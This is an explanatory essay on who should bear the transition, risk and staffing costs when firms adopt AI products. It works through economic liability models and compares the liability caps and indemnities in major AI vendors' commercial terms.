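# Who should bear the costs when AI vendors change how their clients operate

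## What costs arise when a client reorganises around an AI product, and which are externalities?

An organisation that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) product into its work takes on costs beyond the product's price. It redesigns jobs and procedures, answers for the system's mistakes, and often employs fewer people afterwards. AI vendors usually cap or disclaim responsibility for these costs in their contracts. Some lawyers and economists want vendors to bear part of them through legal liability, contract terms or special taxes. Others would leave them with the organisations that choose to adopt AI, because those organisations also collect the savings.

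Who should bear a cost depends largely on what kind of cost it is. A firm that pays to retrain its staff is making an investment it expects to earn back. A job applicant rejected by a faulty screening tool never agreed to bear that cost and gets nothing in return. A clerk who loses a job to the software loses income, but the firm's customers may pay less as a result. Economists treat these cases differently and disagree with one another about the clerk's.

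### The chain of actors

AI products usually reach their users through several companies. A provider trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others. An integrator builds a product on that model for a particular job, such as answering customers or sorting insurance claims. The client uses the product in its own work. Outsiders are people who are affected by the product but have no contract with the company that sold it, such as the client's employees, customers and job applicants. A vendor is any company that sells an AI product to a client, so a provider that sells directly is a vendor too.

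*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same chain, but calls the parties developer, deployer, user and recipient. (The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" for the client instead.) Its main point is that knowledge is split among the parties. The provider knows its model's limitations and typical failures but not how any given client will use it. The integrator fits the model to the setting where harm could occur, but is often a smaller company with less technical skill. The client understands its own business best but may know nothing of the weaknesses the others have found. Commercial secrecy sometimes prevents the parties from sharing what they know, and sometimes nobody knows about a fault because it appears only when different companies' components are used together in live operation.

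Contracts and statutes shift costs along this chain in a few standard ways. A liability cap is a contract term that limits how much one party can recover from the other. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance, reports that vendors commonly set the cap at the fees the client has paid and exclude whole classes of loss, such as lost profits. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from a stated kind of claim, so one given by a vendor protects the client. Vendors tend to draft theirs narrowly. According to the briefing, some cover intellectual property claims, but standard ones do not typically cover an AI agent's actions, such as rejecting a job applicant out of bias.

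A levy is a compulsory charge, in this case on AI sales, AI use or automation, that the state can collect without a contract or a lawsuit. The payer gets nothing specific in return, and the people who lost out receive the money only if the legislature sends it to them. The company that pays the levy may recover some of it through higher prices, as Faivre and Cen explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

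### Three kinds of cost, and an invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer employs 60 claims clerks at $60,000 a year each. It then contracts with an integrator, at $500,000 a year, for a claims-handling agent, an AI system that does the work itself instead of only advising a person. The integrator, which has no other client, runs the agent on a provider's model and pays the provider $100,000 a year. The insurer spends $700,000 once on redesigning its procedures and cuts 40 of the clerks, which saves it $2.4 million a year in wages.

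On these figures, the insurer is $1.9 million a year better off after the integrator's fee, and the redesign pays for itself in under five months. Later, the insurer discovers that the agent has been refusing valid claims, and these refusals cost the insurer $3 million. The provider then retires the model, and the insurer spends $200,000 retesting the agent with a replacement.

Three kinds of cost arise when a client reorganises around an AI product. Transition costs are what the client spends to fit its work to the product by redesigning procedures, retraining people, and retesting whenever the underlying technology changes. Risk costs come from errors, outages, and legal claims. Staffing costs are the jobs and wages that workers lose.

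| Sum | Kind | Who bears it at first |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 a year, insurer to integrator | Price of the product | Insurer |
| $100,000 a year, integrator to provider | Price of the model | Integrator, out of the insurer's fee |
| $700,000 once, for redesign | Transition | Insurer |
| $2.4 million a year in clerks' pay | Staffing | The 40 clerks (the insurer saves this sum) |
| $3 million, for wrongly refused claims | Risk | Insurer |
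| $200,000, for retesting | Transition | Insurer |

At first, neither vendor bears any of the transition, risk or staffing costs. The $3 million equals six years of the integrator's fees and thirty years of the provider's, so paying even a modest share of it would change how much the business is worth to them.

The $3 million should also cover only the extra expense of having refused the claims: investigation, lawyers, compensation and penalties. It should exclude the claims themselves, which the insurer owed all along. It also leaves out whatever the policyholders suffered and never recovered, including unrecorded costs to people who borrowed at a high rate to mend a roof, or who took the refusal as final and never complained.

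### When the client's cost is part of the bargain

The first argument for leaving costs with the client is that the contract price can already reflect who carries the risk. Suppose both the insurer and the integrator think a $3 million failure has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year. The expected cost is then $300,000 a year, so an integrator that agreed to carry the risk would need to charge roughly $800,000 instead of $500,000. An insurer that prefers the cheaper contract saves $300,000 a year in exchange for carrying the risk, and if the failure happens, it has lost a bet at fair odds. Making the integrator pay afterwards would give the insurer cover it declined to buy. Clifford Chance, writing for buyers, acknowledges this trade-off between the cost of a product and the split of liability.

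The $700,000 redesign is an even easier case. The insurer knew about it beforehand, decided how much to spend, and expected the savings to cover it, so nobody else has an obvious reason to contribute.

All this depends on the client knowing what it is buying. Suppose the true odds are one in ten but the insurer believes they are one in fifty. It now expects to lose only $60,000 a year, so an $800,000 contract with full cover looks like a bad deal, and an honest integrator that offers one loses the sale. The insurer probably buys the agent either way, given the $2.4 million it saves, but its mistake may lead it to keep too few clerks to check refusals. Three extra clerks would cost $180,000 a year. At the true odds, they would be worth keeping if they prevented more than 60 percent of the expected loss. At the odds the insurer believes, even one clerk would have to prevent the entire expected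 loss to break even. So it cuts 40 jobs when it should perhaps have cut 37. Reed and colleagues describe knowledge as scattered along the chain, so this could happen without anyone lying.

Weak bargaining power is a less clear-cut complaint. Clifford Chance warns that clients who buy off-the-shelf tools may get no chance to negotiate, while those who pay substantial sums can often obtain better terms. But the price of a take-it-or-leave-it contract can still fairly reflect its harsh terms. A client who understands a harsh term will pay less for the product, so even a powerful vendor has some reason to offer protection when it is worth more to the client than it costs to provide. Bargaining power mainly determines who keeps the gains. An imbalance does more harm when clients cannot judge the terms, or when every vendor offers the same terms and no client can pay extra for protection.

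A client's bargaining position can also weaken after it signs. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, observe that applications built around one model's peculiarities may be costly to move to another. Before signing, the insurer could choose among vendors, but it has now spent $700,000 and let 40 people go. If switching to a rival's agent at the same fee required another redesign of that size, the integrator could raise its fees by any total below $700,000 and staying would still be cheaper for the insurer. The $200,000 of retesting arises in a similar way. The provider chooses when to retire the model, and the insurer pays because its work now depends on that model.

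Arthur Pigou analysed this trap among tenant farmers in *The Economics of Welfare*, the book from which most later work on the subject descends. A tenant who improved rented land knew that the landlord could raise the rent in response, and that he could claim compensation only by giving up the farm. Tenants therefore invested too little, and near the end of a lease some took so much out of the soil that yields stayed low for years. An English law of 1875 set terms for compensation but allowed the parties to contract out of them, until a law of 1883 prohibited this.

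Pigou saw difficulties in compensating tenants that also apply to AI clients. If landlords refunded whatever an improvement had cost, tenants would spend money on improvements that added no lasting value. Clients would be similarly tempted to spend wastefully on redesigns if vendors had to refund the cost. Having a tribunal set fair rents could also produce absurd results. In Ireland, two brothers split a farm into shares of equal value, and the courts cut the good farmer's rent by 7.5 percent and the bad farmer's by 17.5 percent.

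### Harm outside the contract: Pigou and Coase

A landlord and tenant can at least improve matters by writing a better lease. Pigou put harm to third parties in a separate class because a better contract does not help there. In these cases, one person serves a paying customer and also injures other people who cannot obtain compensation. One of Pigou's examples is a landowner who preserves game and whose rabbits overrun the neighbouring land. If the neighbour is the landowner's tenant, the rent adjusts to reflect the damage. Otherwise, the landowner has no financial reason to control the rabbits and will keep too many.

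Economists now call such a cost an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it and that the price does not reflect it. Pigou proposed that the state make the activity more expensive, most obviously with a tax. A charge equal to the damage leads whoever causes it to weigh that damage along with their other expenses. He pointed to special taxes on alcohol and to the British duties on petrol and motor cars, which paid for the roads that cars wore out.

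The insurer's policyholders partly fit this description. They have a contract with the insurer but no say in its choice of agent. When they complain and the insurer compensates them in full, the cost returns to the companies, and any remaining dispute is between the insurer and its vendors over the terms they agreed. The costs of refusals that nobody corrects remain external. Pigou's reasoning also leaves open which company to charge, because he had in mind one producer whose activity does the damage. Here, a provider trained the model, an integrator built the agent, and an insurer decided to let it refuse claims with 20 clerks left in the department.

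In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) argued that economists who followed Pigou had framed the matter wrongly. Stopping A from harming B harms A, so the aim should be to avoid the greater harm. His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third does $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, and he forgoes that payment by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. The legal rule affects how money is divided between the two men, but not the size of the herd.

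The same reasoning applies to the insurer and its integrator, provided both can foresee the losses. Suppose $1 million of extra testing would have prevented the $3 million in losses. An integrator that is liable for refusals, and can afford to pay for them, does the testing because it is cheaper than covering the losses. If the integrator is not liable, the insurer pays it between $1 million and $3 million to do the testing. If the testing had cost $4 million, neither company would have wanted it under either rule.

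Coase called the assumption behind this result very unrealistic because bargaining costs money. People have to find each other, negotiate, draft a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When those costs exceed the gain from a deal, they make no deal, and the outcome depends on who the law initially gave the right to. Coase considered government regulation as an alternative, but noted that it has administrative costs too.

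With AI products, some parties can bargain much more easily than others. An insurer and an integrator already have a contract and can add a clause about testing. Thousands of policyholders cannot organise to buy better testing from an integrator they have never heard of. So Coase's argument supports leaving costs where commercial contracts put them, at least between companies that understand the risks, but gives much less support to leaving costs with outsiders. It also suggests that if a rule shifts liability between two well-informed companies, they may shift the cost back through the price.

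### Why economists disagree about lost jobs

On the standard view, some losses to outsiders are not a reason to charge anyone. If the agent lets the insurer cut its premiums, a rival that never agreed to the change loses customers and profit. This loss comes entirely through prices, since the agent does nothing to the rival's offices or staff. The customers who pay lower premiums gain. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. A real externality changes what other people can produce or enjoy, as when factory smoke dirties the neighbours' washing.

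Pigou thought it was a fallacy to charge innovators for their competitors' losses. He pointed out that the same logic would have required railways to compensate canals, and towns to hold back electric lighting to protect their gasworks. Buyers gain whatever the old producers lose through a fall in price.

The $2.4 million a year that the 40 clerks lose in pay is a transfer, not an externality, because the insurer saves the same amount and competition may lead it to pass some of the saving to policyholders. Even Faivre and Cen, who see strong reasons to tax AI, write that the substitution of labour "is not itself an externality". Costinot and Werning (2019) go further with a general model in which technological progress is always welcome, even when the government has only limited taxes with which to respond. They derive formulas for taxing new technologies in order to share the gains more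 evenly, which is a respectable aim but a different one from correcting a price that leaves out part of the cost.

Pigou's proof, however, was about old machines, and it is harder to apply to people. The $2.4 million frees resources for the rest of the economy only if the clerks go on to do other valuable work. If all 40 spend a year looking for jobs, the insurer saves the same amount, but nobody gains the use of their labour that year. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long displaced workers stay idle and what stops them from moving to new work sooner.

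Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, accept that the harm occurs through wages but still find it inefficient, because displaced workers take time to find new work and cannot borrow enough to live on meanwhile. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, identifies a cost that does not depend on wages. Retraining places are limited, so each newly displaced worker lengthens the queue for everyone else. In his model, one more job loss at the peak of displacement costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings; five years later the figure is 0.46. Faivre and Cen add the cost to the public budget, which loses payroll tax just as more people need support. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, add the sales that other firms lose when laid-off workers spend less.

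These results come from models and depend on assumptions about retraining, credit and demand, and above all about whether AI mostly replaces workers. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, calculate that an AI tax designed for AI that replaces workers does large damage if AI instead makes them more productive, and that the opposite mistake does as much damage.

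Even if these arguments hold, the externality is not the clerks' $2.4 million, because most of that sum is a transfer from the clerks to the insurer and perhaps its customers. The losses beyond that transfer might justify a corrective charge. They are the months of idle labour that better credit or more retraining places would have prevented, the longer waits for other people who need those places, and the public spending needed to deal with both. These losses could total far less than $2.4 million a year or, if many firms cut staff at once, much more than a single insurer's accounts would suggest.

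## Is it better to make the provider or the client liable for errors?

Errors differ from lost jobs in that somebody in the chain could often have prevented them. The best-known rule for assigning such losses comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the party able to avoid a loss most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider, should bear it. Suppose the insurer can catch a wrongful refusal by paying a clerk $10 to read the file, while the integrator would have to spend $50 per refusal on better testing. The insurer should then pay for wrongful refusals, even though the integrator's software made the mistake. A court that follows this rule only has to pick the right company, because a company that bears the losses has its own reasons to work out how many files its clerks should read.

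Courts will often be unsure which party could have prevented the error at the lowest cost. Calabresi's fallback was to put the loss on whoever can most easily pay someone else to prevent it. This rule spares the policyholders, who cannot buy better testing, but it does not determine whether the insurer, the integrator or the provider should bear the loss.

### The case for charging the client

The client decides whether to use AI, for which decisions, and with how much supervision. The provider rarely knows these details. Benjamin Laufer, who researches AI regulation at Cornell Tech, argues against regulating only the companies closest to the user. But he accepts in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that those companies best understand how people use the model.

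Client liability also keeps careful clients from paying for careless clients' errors. If the provider had to pay for every client's errors, it would raise its prices to recover the money. Unless it could monitor how each client worked, it would charge them all about the same. An insurer that employed three extra clerks to review refusals would then help pay for the mistakes of a rival that employed none.

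The client also collects the savings. The insurer gains $1.9 million a year from its agent. If it also has to pay for wrongful refusals, it must weigh those payments against that gain, and it may decide that some claims should never go to the agent. A provider can make the model more accurate, but it usually cannot decide which claims the agent handles.

### When both sides can reduce the harm

Calabresi's rule works best when one party can take most of the useful precautions. With AI products, those precautions are usually divided among several parties in the supply chain. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyses accidents that both sides can help to prevent, and its reasoning also applies to the insurer and its integrator.

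The expected loss from wrongful refusals was $300,000 a year. Suppose the integrator can spend $60,000 a year on testing, and the insurer can spend the same amount on a clerk who reviews refusals. Either precaution alone would cut the expected loss to $180,000, and both together would cut it to $80,000.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
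| Testing only, or clerk only | $60,000 | $180,000 | $240,000 |
| Both | $120,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 |

If the integrator must always pay for the loss, the insurer has no reason to hire the clerk. If the insurer must always pay, the integrator has no reason to test. Either rule brings the total cost to $240,000 and wastes $40,000 a year, unless the companies agree to a better arrangement in their contract.

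Both parties will take precautions if liability depends on care. If the integrator pays only when it failed to test, it will test, because the $60,000 cost of testing is less than the loss it would otherwise face. The insurer then bears the remaining loss, so it hires the clerk, who costs $60,000 and saves $100,000. Making the integrator pay unless the insurer failed to check also leads both to take precautions.

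Rules of this kind require a court to determine what adequate care is and whether the company took it. A judge can fairly easily establish whether the insurer employed a clerk to review refusals, but would find it much harder to say whether a provider did enough to clean up its training data. A company that pays for all the harm it causes, careless or not, has a reason to take even precautions that no court could observe.

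### Defendants who cannot pay

These incentives don't work properly on a company that cannot pay the full damages, which lawyers call "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this case. Suppose the integrator has $1 million in assets and a one in ten chance each year of a failure that does $3 million of harm. The expected harm is $300,000 a year, but the integrator expects to lose only $100,000 because it cannot lose more than it owns. It would therefore turn down a $150,000 testing programme that removed the risk completely. It also has little reason to insure against the other $2 million in damages, which is why compulsory insurance is a common proposal.

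A liability cap has a similar effect on a rich company. If the cap is one year's fees ($500,000), the integrator expects to pay at most $50,000 a year for failures. Apart from the business it might lose, it has no reason to spend more than that to prevent them.

So the cheapest avoider may be the wrong company to hold liable. One remedy is to make a second company pay what the first cannot. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) discusses earlier work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier on products whose users injure other people. Hay and Spier found that making users alone liable works well if the users can pay and everyone can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. If users cannot pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer pay the rest.

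### A model of checking and accuracy

De Chiara and colleagues study what happens when buyers cannot see how much the manufacturer has invested, which is the normal situation with AI. Their model has one provider (the "developer") and one client (the "operator"), an expert such as a physician whose decisions can harm somebody else.

The physician can either operate or prescribe an established drug, which harms nobody and has a value of zero in the model. Operating is worth V to the physician. If the patient is unsuitable, which happens with probability q, the operation also does the patient harm H, which is larger than V, and the physician loses d in reputation.

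Before deciding, the physician can buy a recommendation from an AI system. The system relies on sound information and gives the right answer with probability ρ, which is called its accuracy. Otherwise it hallucinates, producing a plausible answer that has no real basis and is right half the time by luck. The recommendation is therefore correct with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2, so a system with an accuracy of 0.8 gives a correct recommendation 90% of the time.

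Suppose 20% of patients are unsuitable. Out of 1,000 patients, the AI recommends operating on 720 of the 800 suitable ones and 20 of the 200 unsuitable ones. When the AI recommends operating, the physician can be about 97% sure (720/740) that the patient is suitable, up from 80% beforehand.

The physician can also check the recommendation, at a cost k. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never flags a sound answer. If m is 0.8, checking all 740 favourable recommendations exposes 80 of them as baseless. Sixteen of those were for unsuitable patients. The other 64 were for patients who happened to be suitable, but who now get the drug because the physician no longer has good grounds to operate. Of the 660 remaining recommendations, 656 (99.4%) are for suitable patients.

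Carrying out 740 checks would prevent 16 harmful operations but also mean forgoing 64 good ones. This makes sense if the harm prevented would cost more than the checks and the lost good operations combined, but the physician's decision will depend on who pays for the harm.

**If the client is liable**, the physician bears the full cost of both a bad operation and checking. De Chiara and colleagues show that the physician then makes the best decisions about checking and operating, given the AI's accuracy, but the provider does nothing to improve that accuracy. Clients know the general standard of the technology, ρ₀, but cannot see whether this provider has spent money on exceeding it. The provider cannot charge for an improvement that clients cannot observe, so it does not spend the money, and clients correctly expect this.

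**If the provider is liable**, it invests in accuracy because each improvement lowers the damages it expects to pay. It still invests less than would be ideal, because it ignores some of what the client gains from better advice. The physician remains liable for operating against the AI's advice, but risks only reputation by following a bad recommendation. If reputation matters little, the physician acts on every favourable recommendation without checking it.

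De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with invented values: V and d are 4, H is 20, 30% of patients are unsuitable, and a check costs 0.2 and detects 80% of hallucinations. The results for two levels of starting accuracy are as follows.

| Starting accuracy | Who is liable | Does the client check? | Final accuracy | Patients harmed per 1,000 | Good operations per 1,000 | Joint gain per patient |
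|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Client | Yes | 0.40 | 18 | 322 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | Provider | No | 0.55 | 67 | 544 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | Client | Yes | 0.80 | 6 | 574 | 2.04 |
| 0.8 | Provider | No | 0.89 | 16 | 662 | 2.19 |

The joint gain is what the provider and the client earn together after compensating patients in full. Client liability produces a larger joint gain than provider liability when the AI's starting accuracy is below about 0.65, and a smaller one above that. Checks find fewer errors as the technology improves, but each check costs the same. Above about 0.89, the physician would not check under either rule, so client liability has no benefit, while provider liability still makes the AI more accurate.

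In this model, the better rule can harm more people. At a starting accuracy of 0.8, provider liability harms 16 patients in 1,000 and client liability harms six. Provider liability still comes out ahead because 88 more suitable patients get a useful operation and nobody spends money on checks. That comparison assumes compensation fully makes up for a patient's injury. If it does not, the ten additional injuries should count for more, which is a reason to keep the client liable for longer.

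The 30% risk also matters because it makes operating without advice not worthwhile on average. De Chiara and colleagues call an activity low-risk if it is worthwhile on average even without the AI. For low-risk activities, the client makes the same decisions whoever is liable, and only provider liability improves accuracy, so provider liability is always better. This is nearly the opposite of a common intuition that the provider should be liable for dangerous uses and the client for routine ones.

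They also find that provider liability can make a client with a lot of reputation at stake too cautious. Such a physician might be happy to use a mediocre AI system and check its advice. But if the provider pays for harm, the physician may no longer find checking worth the trouble and, knowing this, may avoid the AI and stick to the drug. Better checking can also make the AI worse. If the provider is liable but the client catches 80% of hallucinations, the provider saves 80% less from any given improvement in accuracy, so it may invest less than it should.

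### Can clients really check?

In this model, client liability is better than provider liability only when it leads the client to check the AI's output. The better choice therefore depends largely on how well people can check that output and how much checking costs.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are pessimistic about people's ability to check AI work. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely were those whose output a person can verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. As AI agents take on longer tasks, the work gets cheaper to produce, but checking it still takes human time. They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people become experts partly by doing the junior work that firms now automate. The insurer has 20 clerks left, and in ten years it might have nobody who learned to assess claims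 by hand. Catalini and colleagues warn that if another AI system does the checking, the two may share blind spots.

Their argument is theoretical, and checking costs surely vary widely between tasks. Tests show whether a program passes or fails, but a bad refusal may go unnoticed for months. Where their argument holds, though, De Chiara's model supports provider liability, because a client that cannot check at a reasonable cost gives up nothing useful when the provider takes over the risk.

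Catalini and colleagues, by contrast, worry that firms will use unchecked agents anyway, because the firms keep the gains while other people carry much of the risk. That is a reason to make clients pay for harm to outsiders, at least until somebody else does. De Chiara and colleagues likewise find that no liability at all combines the faults of both rules, because the client checks too little and the provider invests nothing.

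### Liability that depends on the client's checking

Shavell's approach of tying liability to care suggests a compromise, which De Chiara and colleagues also examine. The client is liable for harm if it did not check the AI's recommendation, and the provider is liable if the client did check.

This gives clients a strong reason to check, and it gives the provider a reason to invest, because the provider expects to be liable for any errors the clients miss. The case for plain client liability is then much weaker. De Chiara and colleagues find that it can still be the better rule only if checking is worthwhile, the technology is moderately accurate, the client's reputation matters little, and a court cannot find out what the check revealed.

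The compromise fails once the technology is good enough that clients stop checking for errors, because they become liable again and the provider stops investing. Unconditional provider liability works better at that stage.

The other weakness is that clients may check only for legal cover, because a worse check shifts more liability to the provider. For example, a favourable recommendation in a low-risk decision might leave a 2.7% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, an expected liability of about $2,700. The client remains liable for the errors it knows about, so a check that exposes nine hallucinations in ten shifts only about $270 to the provider, while one that exposes one in ten shifts about $2,430. A court would need to look into the quality of the check as well as whether it took place, and De Chiara and colleagues accept that the cost of litigating this could be unreasonably high.

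Splitting the damages between the provider and the client is simpler. A larger share for the client makes it check more carefully but gives the provider less reason to invest in preventing errors, so the right split depends on whether checking or investment matters more in a given use.

All of these results are theoretical, and the values in the illustration are made up. De Chiara and colleagues assume that there is one provider with no competitors, that there is no integrator, that the client correctly predicts what the provider will do, and that both parties can pay for any harm. They also assume that the parties cannot shift liability between themselves by contract. This is a big assumption for commercial buyers, although product liability law often restricts such terms.

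The most important assumption is that clients can't see how accurate the system is. If they could, the provider could charge more for a better system, and De Chiara and colleagues show that client liability would then produce both the right amount of checking and the right investment. So the case for client liability is probably strongest when somebody gives clients reliable information about how often the system fails at the job they want it to do.

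### When a duty on one company lets another relax

*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) reaches a less reassuring conclusion about putting responsibility downstream. It models a provider and an integrator, where De Chiara and colleagues modeled a provider and a client, and it examines minimum safety standards rather than liability for harm.

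The provider first decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety. The integrator sees the result, adds its own improvements, and sells the product. The two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the provider's model, the finished product, or both.

An earlier draft under the same title, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), includes a safety-only version, where the arithmetic is easiest to follow. Suppose revenue equals the safety of the finished product, the companies split it equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or about 0.19.

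Now the regulator requires finished products to reach a safety level of 0.40 and requires nothing of the provider. The product is already at 0.50. But if the provider adds no safety, the integrator will supply the whole 0.40 itself, because that earns it a profit of 0.04 and giving up earns it nothing. The provider then collects half of 0.40 without investing anything, and this 0.20 is more than the 0.19 it earned before. So it stops investing, and safety falls to 0.40.

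| Minimum standard | Provider adds | Integrator adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 for the product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the model, 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a standard between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the product backfires by reducing safety. A lower standard gives the provider no reason to change its behaviour. A higher one raises safety, and a standard of 1.00 doubles it. But at 1.00 the provider adds just enough safety to keep the integrator in business and takes all the profit, which would be hard on small integrators.

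Duties on both companies reach the same safety and leave each of them better off than with no rule. They need a regulator for this because the integrator moves last. Once the provider has added 0.50, the integrator would rather add 0.25 than 0.50, because that raises its profit from 0.25 to 0.31. The provider expects this and, because it would be left with 0.13, never makes the larger investment. A standard that binds both companies prevents the integrator from adding less. The standard has to be strict enough, since Laufer and colleagues find that weak duties on both can backfire too. Duties on the provider alone never backfire in their model, though they may achieve less.

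The 2026 paper, which models performance as well as safety, proves that at least one weak standard backfires whenever costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. This happens even if the companies can renegotiate how they split the revenue. In the simulations, though, the standards that backfire fall in a narrow range and do modest damage, while a wider range of standards benefits both companies. The model is stronger evidence that weak downstream rules can backfire than that they usually do.

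It also treats safety as something customers pay for. A standard can backfire only if it is set at or below the level of safety the market already provides. If the danger is to outsiders and buyers do not care about it, the market provides little or no protection against it, so a weak rule can hardly make things worse. The result therefore applies best to failures that paying customers care about, and least to the uncompensated harms that give regulators their strongest reason to act.

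The model also simplifies by assuming that the integrator can always make up for what the provider leaves out by spending more. This seems not to hold in Laufer's own example of software that summarises doctors' notes, because the company that builds it cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. Laufer and colleagues did not measure any real companies or laws, and they say that a government cannot use the model to choose between liability and taxes. Liability may well work differently from a minimum standard, because an integrator that pays for harm still gains from preventing more of it beyond the point where a standard would let it stop.

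The two models also differ on how much it would help to have better information. De Chiara's provider neglects accuracy because the client cannot see it, so trustworthy test results could fix the problem without changing who is liable. In Laufer's game, the integrator sees exactly what the provider has done before adding its own work, and the provider still cuts back, so publishing test results would not help. The provider must have a duty of its own, either by regulation or under a contract that the integrator is strong enough to insist on.

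## What do AI contracts make the vendor pay today?

Under the contracts that AI vendors publish today, the insurer would bear most of its $3 million loss. The large providers promise to pay if somebody sues a customer for infringing copyright or other intellectual property. For most other failures, they limit what they owe to one year's fees. They also promise so little about accuracy that a wrong answer may not breach the contract.

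### One provider's terms, clause by clause

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use its Claude models, including integrators that build products on them. If the integrator in the example used Claude, the integrator, not the insurer, would be Anthropic's customer. The insurer could claim under its contract with the integrator, which would then have to claim against Anthropic itself.

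Before using or sharing an output, the customer must judge whether it suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. In the compromise that De Chiara and colleagues examined, a client that checked the output could pass the remaining liability to the provider. Under these terms, if a clerk reviews a refusal carefully and still misses the error, the provider owes no more than it would have without the review.

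Anthropic supplies the service "as is", meaning the buyer accepts it with its faults, and expressly declines to promise that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. This may matter more than any cap on liability, because a customer that sues for breach of contract has to identify a broken promise. If the model misreads a policy and recommends refusing a valid claim, the customer has no promise of accuracy to rely on.

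The company makes other promises, for example to keep customers' information confidential and not to train models on their content. If it breaks one of these, it still does not have to pay for indirect losses, in which it includes lost profits, lost data, anticipated savings and the cost of buying a substitute. Its total liability cannot exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Both limits apply to claims for negligence and defective products, even when the company could have foreseen the loss. The same limits protect the customer, but a customer has fewer ways to cause its provider a $3 million loss.

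The main exception is the indemnity. If a third party claims that a customer's paid use of the service, or an output from it, infringes intellectual property, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment or approved settlement, with no cap. The indemnity covers claims about the model's training data. It excludes claims that arise from the customer's own inputs, from changes the customer made to the output, or from combining the output with other companies' technology. The last exclusion could be a problem for integrators, because their products are designed to combine technologies, but it applies only to the extent that the combination caused the claim.

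There is a reasonable case for treating copyright differently from errors. The provider chose the training data, and no client can inspect it, so the provider is probably the least-cost avoider. The size of a copyright claim also depends less on how each client uses the model, whereas a wrong answer could cause anything from a wasted minute to $3 million in refused claims.

### How OpenAI and Google compare

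OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, similarly excludes indirect losses and sets a 12-month cap on liability in its May 2025 services agreement. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same exclusion from a later version that took effect in January 2026, and the site's machine-written summary gives the same cap. Google (2026) also sets a 12-month cap in a January copy of its cloud terms. Google Cloud's change log for those terms, with entries up to June 2026, lists no later change to the liability clauses.

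| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about how well the service works | None about accuracy | Service will substantially match its documentation | None that it will be free of errors |
| General cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits and anticipated savings | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, and any lost revenue, profits, savings or goodwill |
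| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees | Indemnities, fraud, infringing the other side's intellectual property, unpaid fees |

OpenAI's terms are somewhat better for customers on paper. A customer could recover more than a year's fees by proving gross negligence, a much worse lapse than ordinary carelessness. Customers can also enforce the promise that the service will match its documentation, but the value of that promise depends on what the documentation says. If it says the model sometimes makes mistakes, a model that does so hasn't broken the promise. OpenAI also disclaims accuracy and makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs.

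OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, are even plainer about who is responsible for AI agents. They make customers responsible for the actions that OpenAI's agents take on their behalf, and for supervising the agents in proportion to the possible consequences. The usual argument for client liability is that customers decide what access, authority and instructions an agent gets. But an agent can also misuse its authority because of a weakness in the model, and the clause doesn't distinguish this from misuse caused by the customer's decisions.

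OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft all cover intellectual property claims over outputs, with conditions. OpenAI withdraws its cover if the customer switched off or ignored relevant safety features, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Google Cloud says it covers claims about both training data and generated output. It limits the extra AI cover to listed services, which included the generally available versions of its Gemini models in April (Google Cloud, 2026). Microsoft makes a comparable copyright promise. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, customers using products with configurable safety systems must follow Microsoft's published safeguards to keep this protection, even if they never change the default settings.

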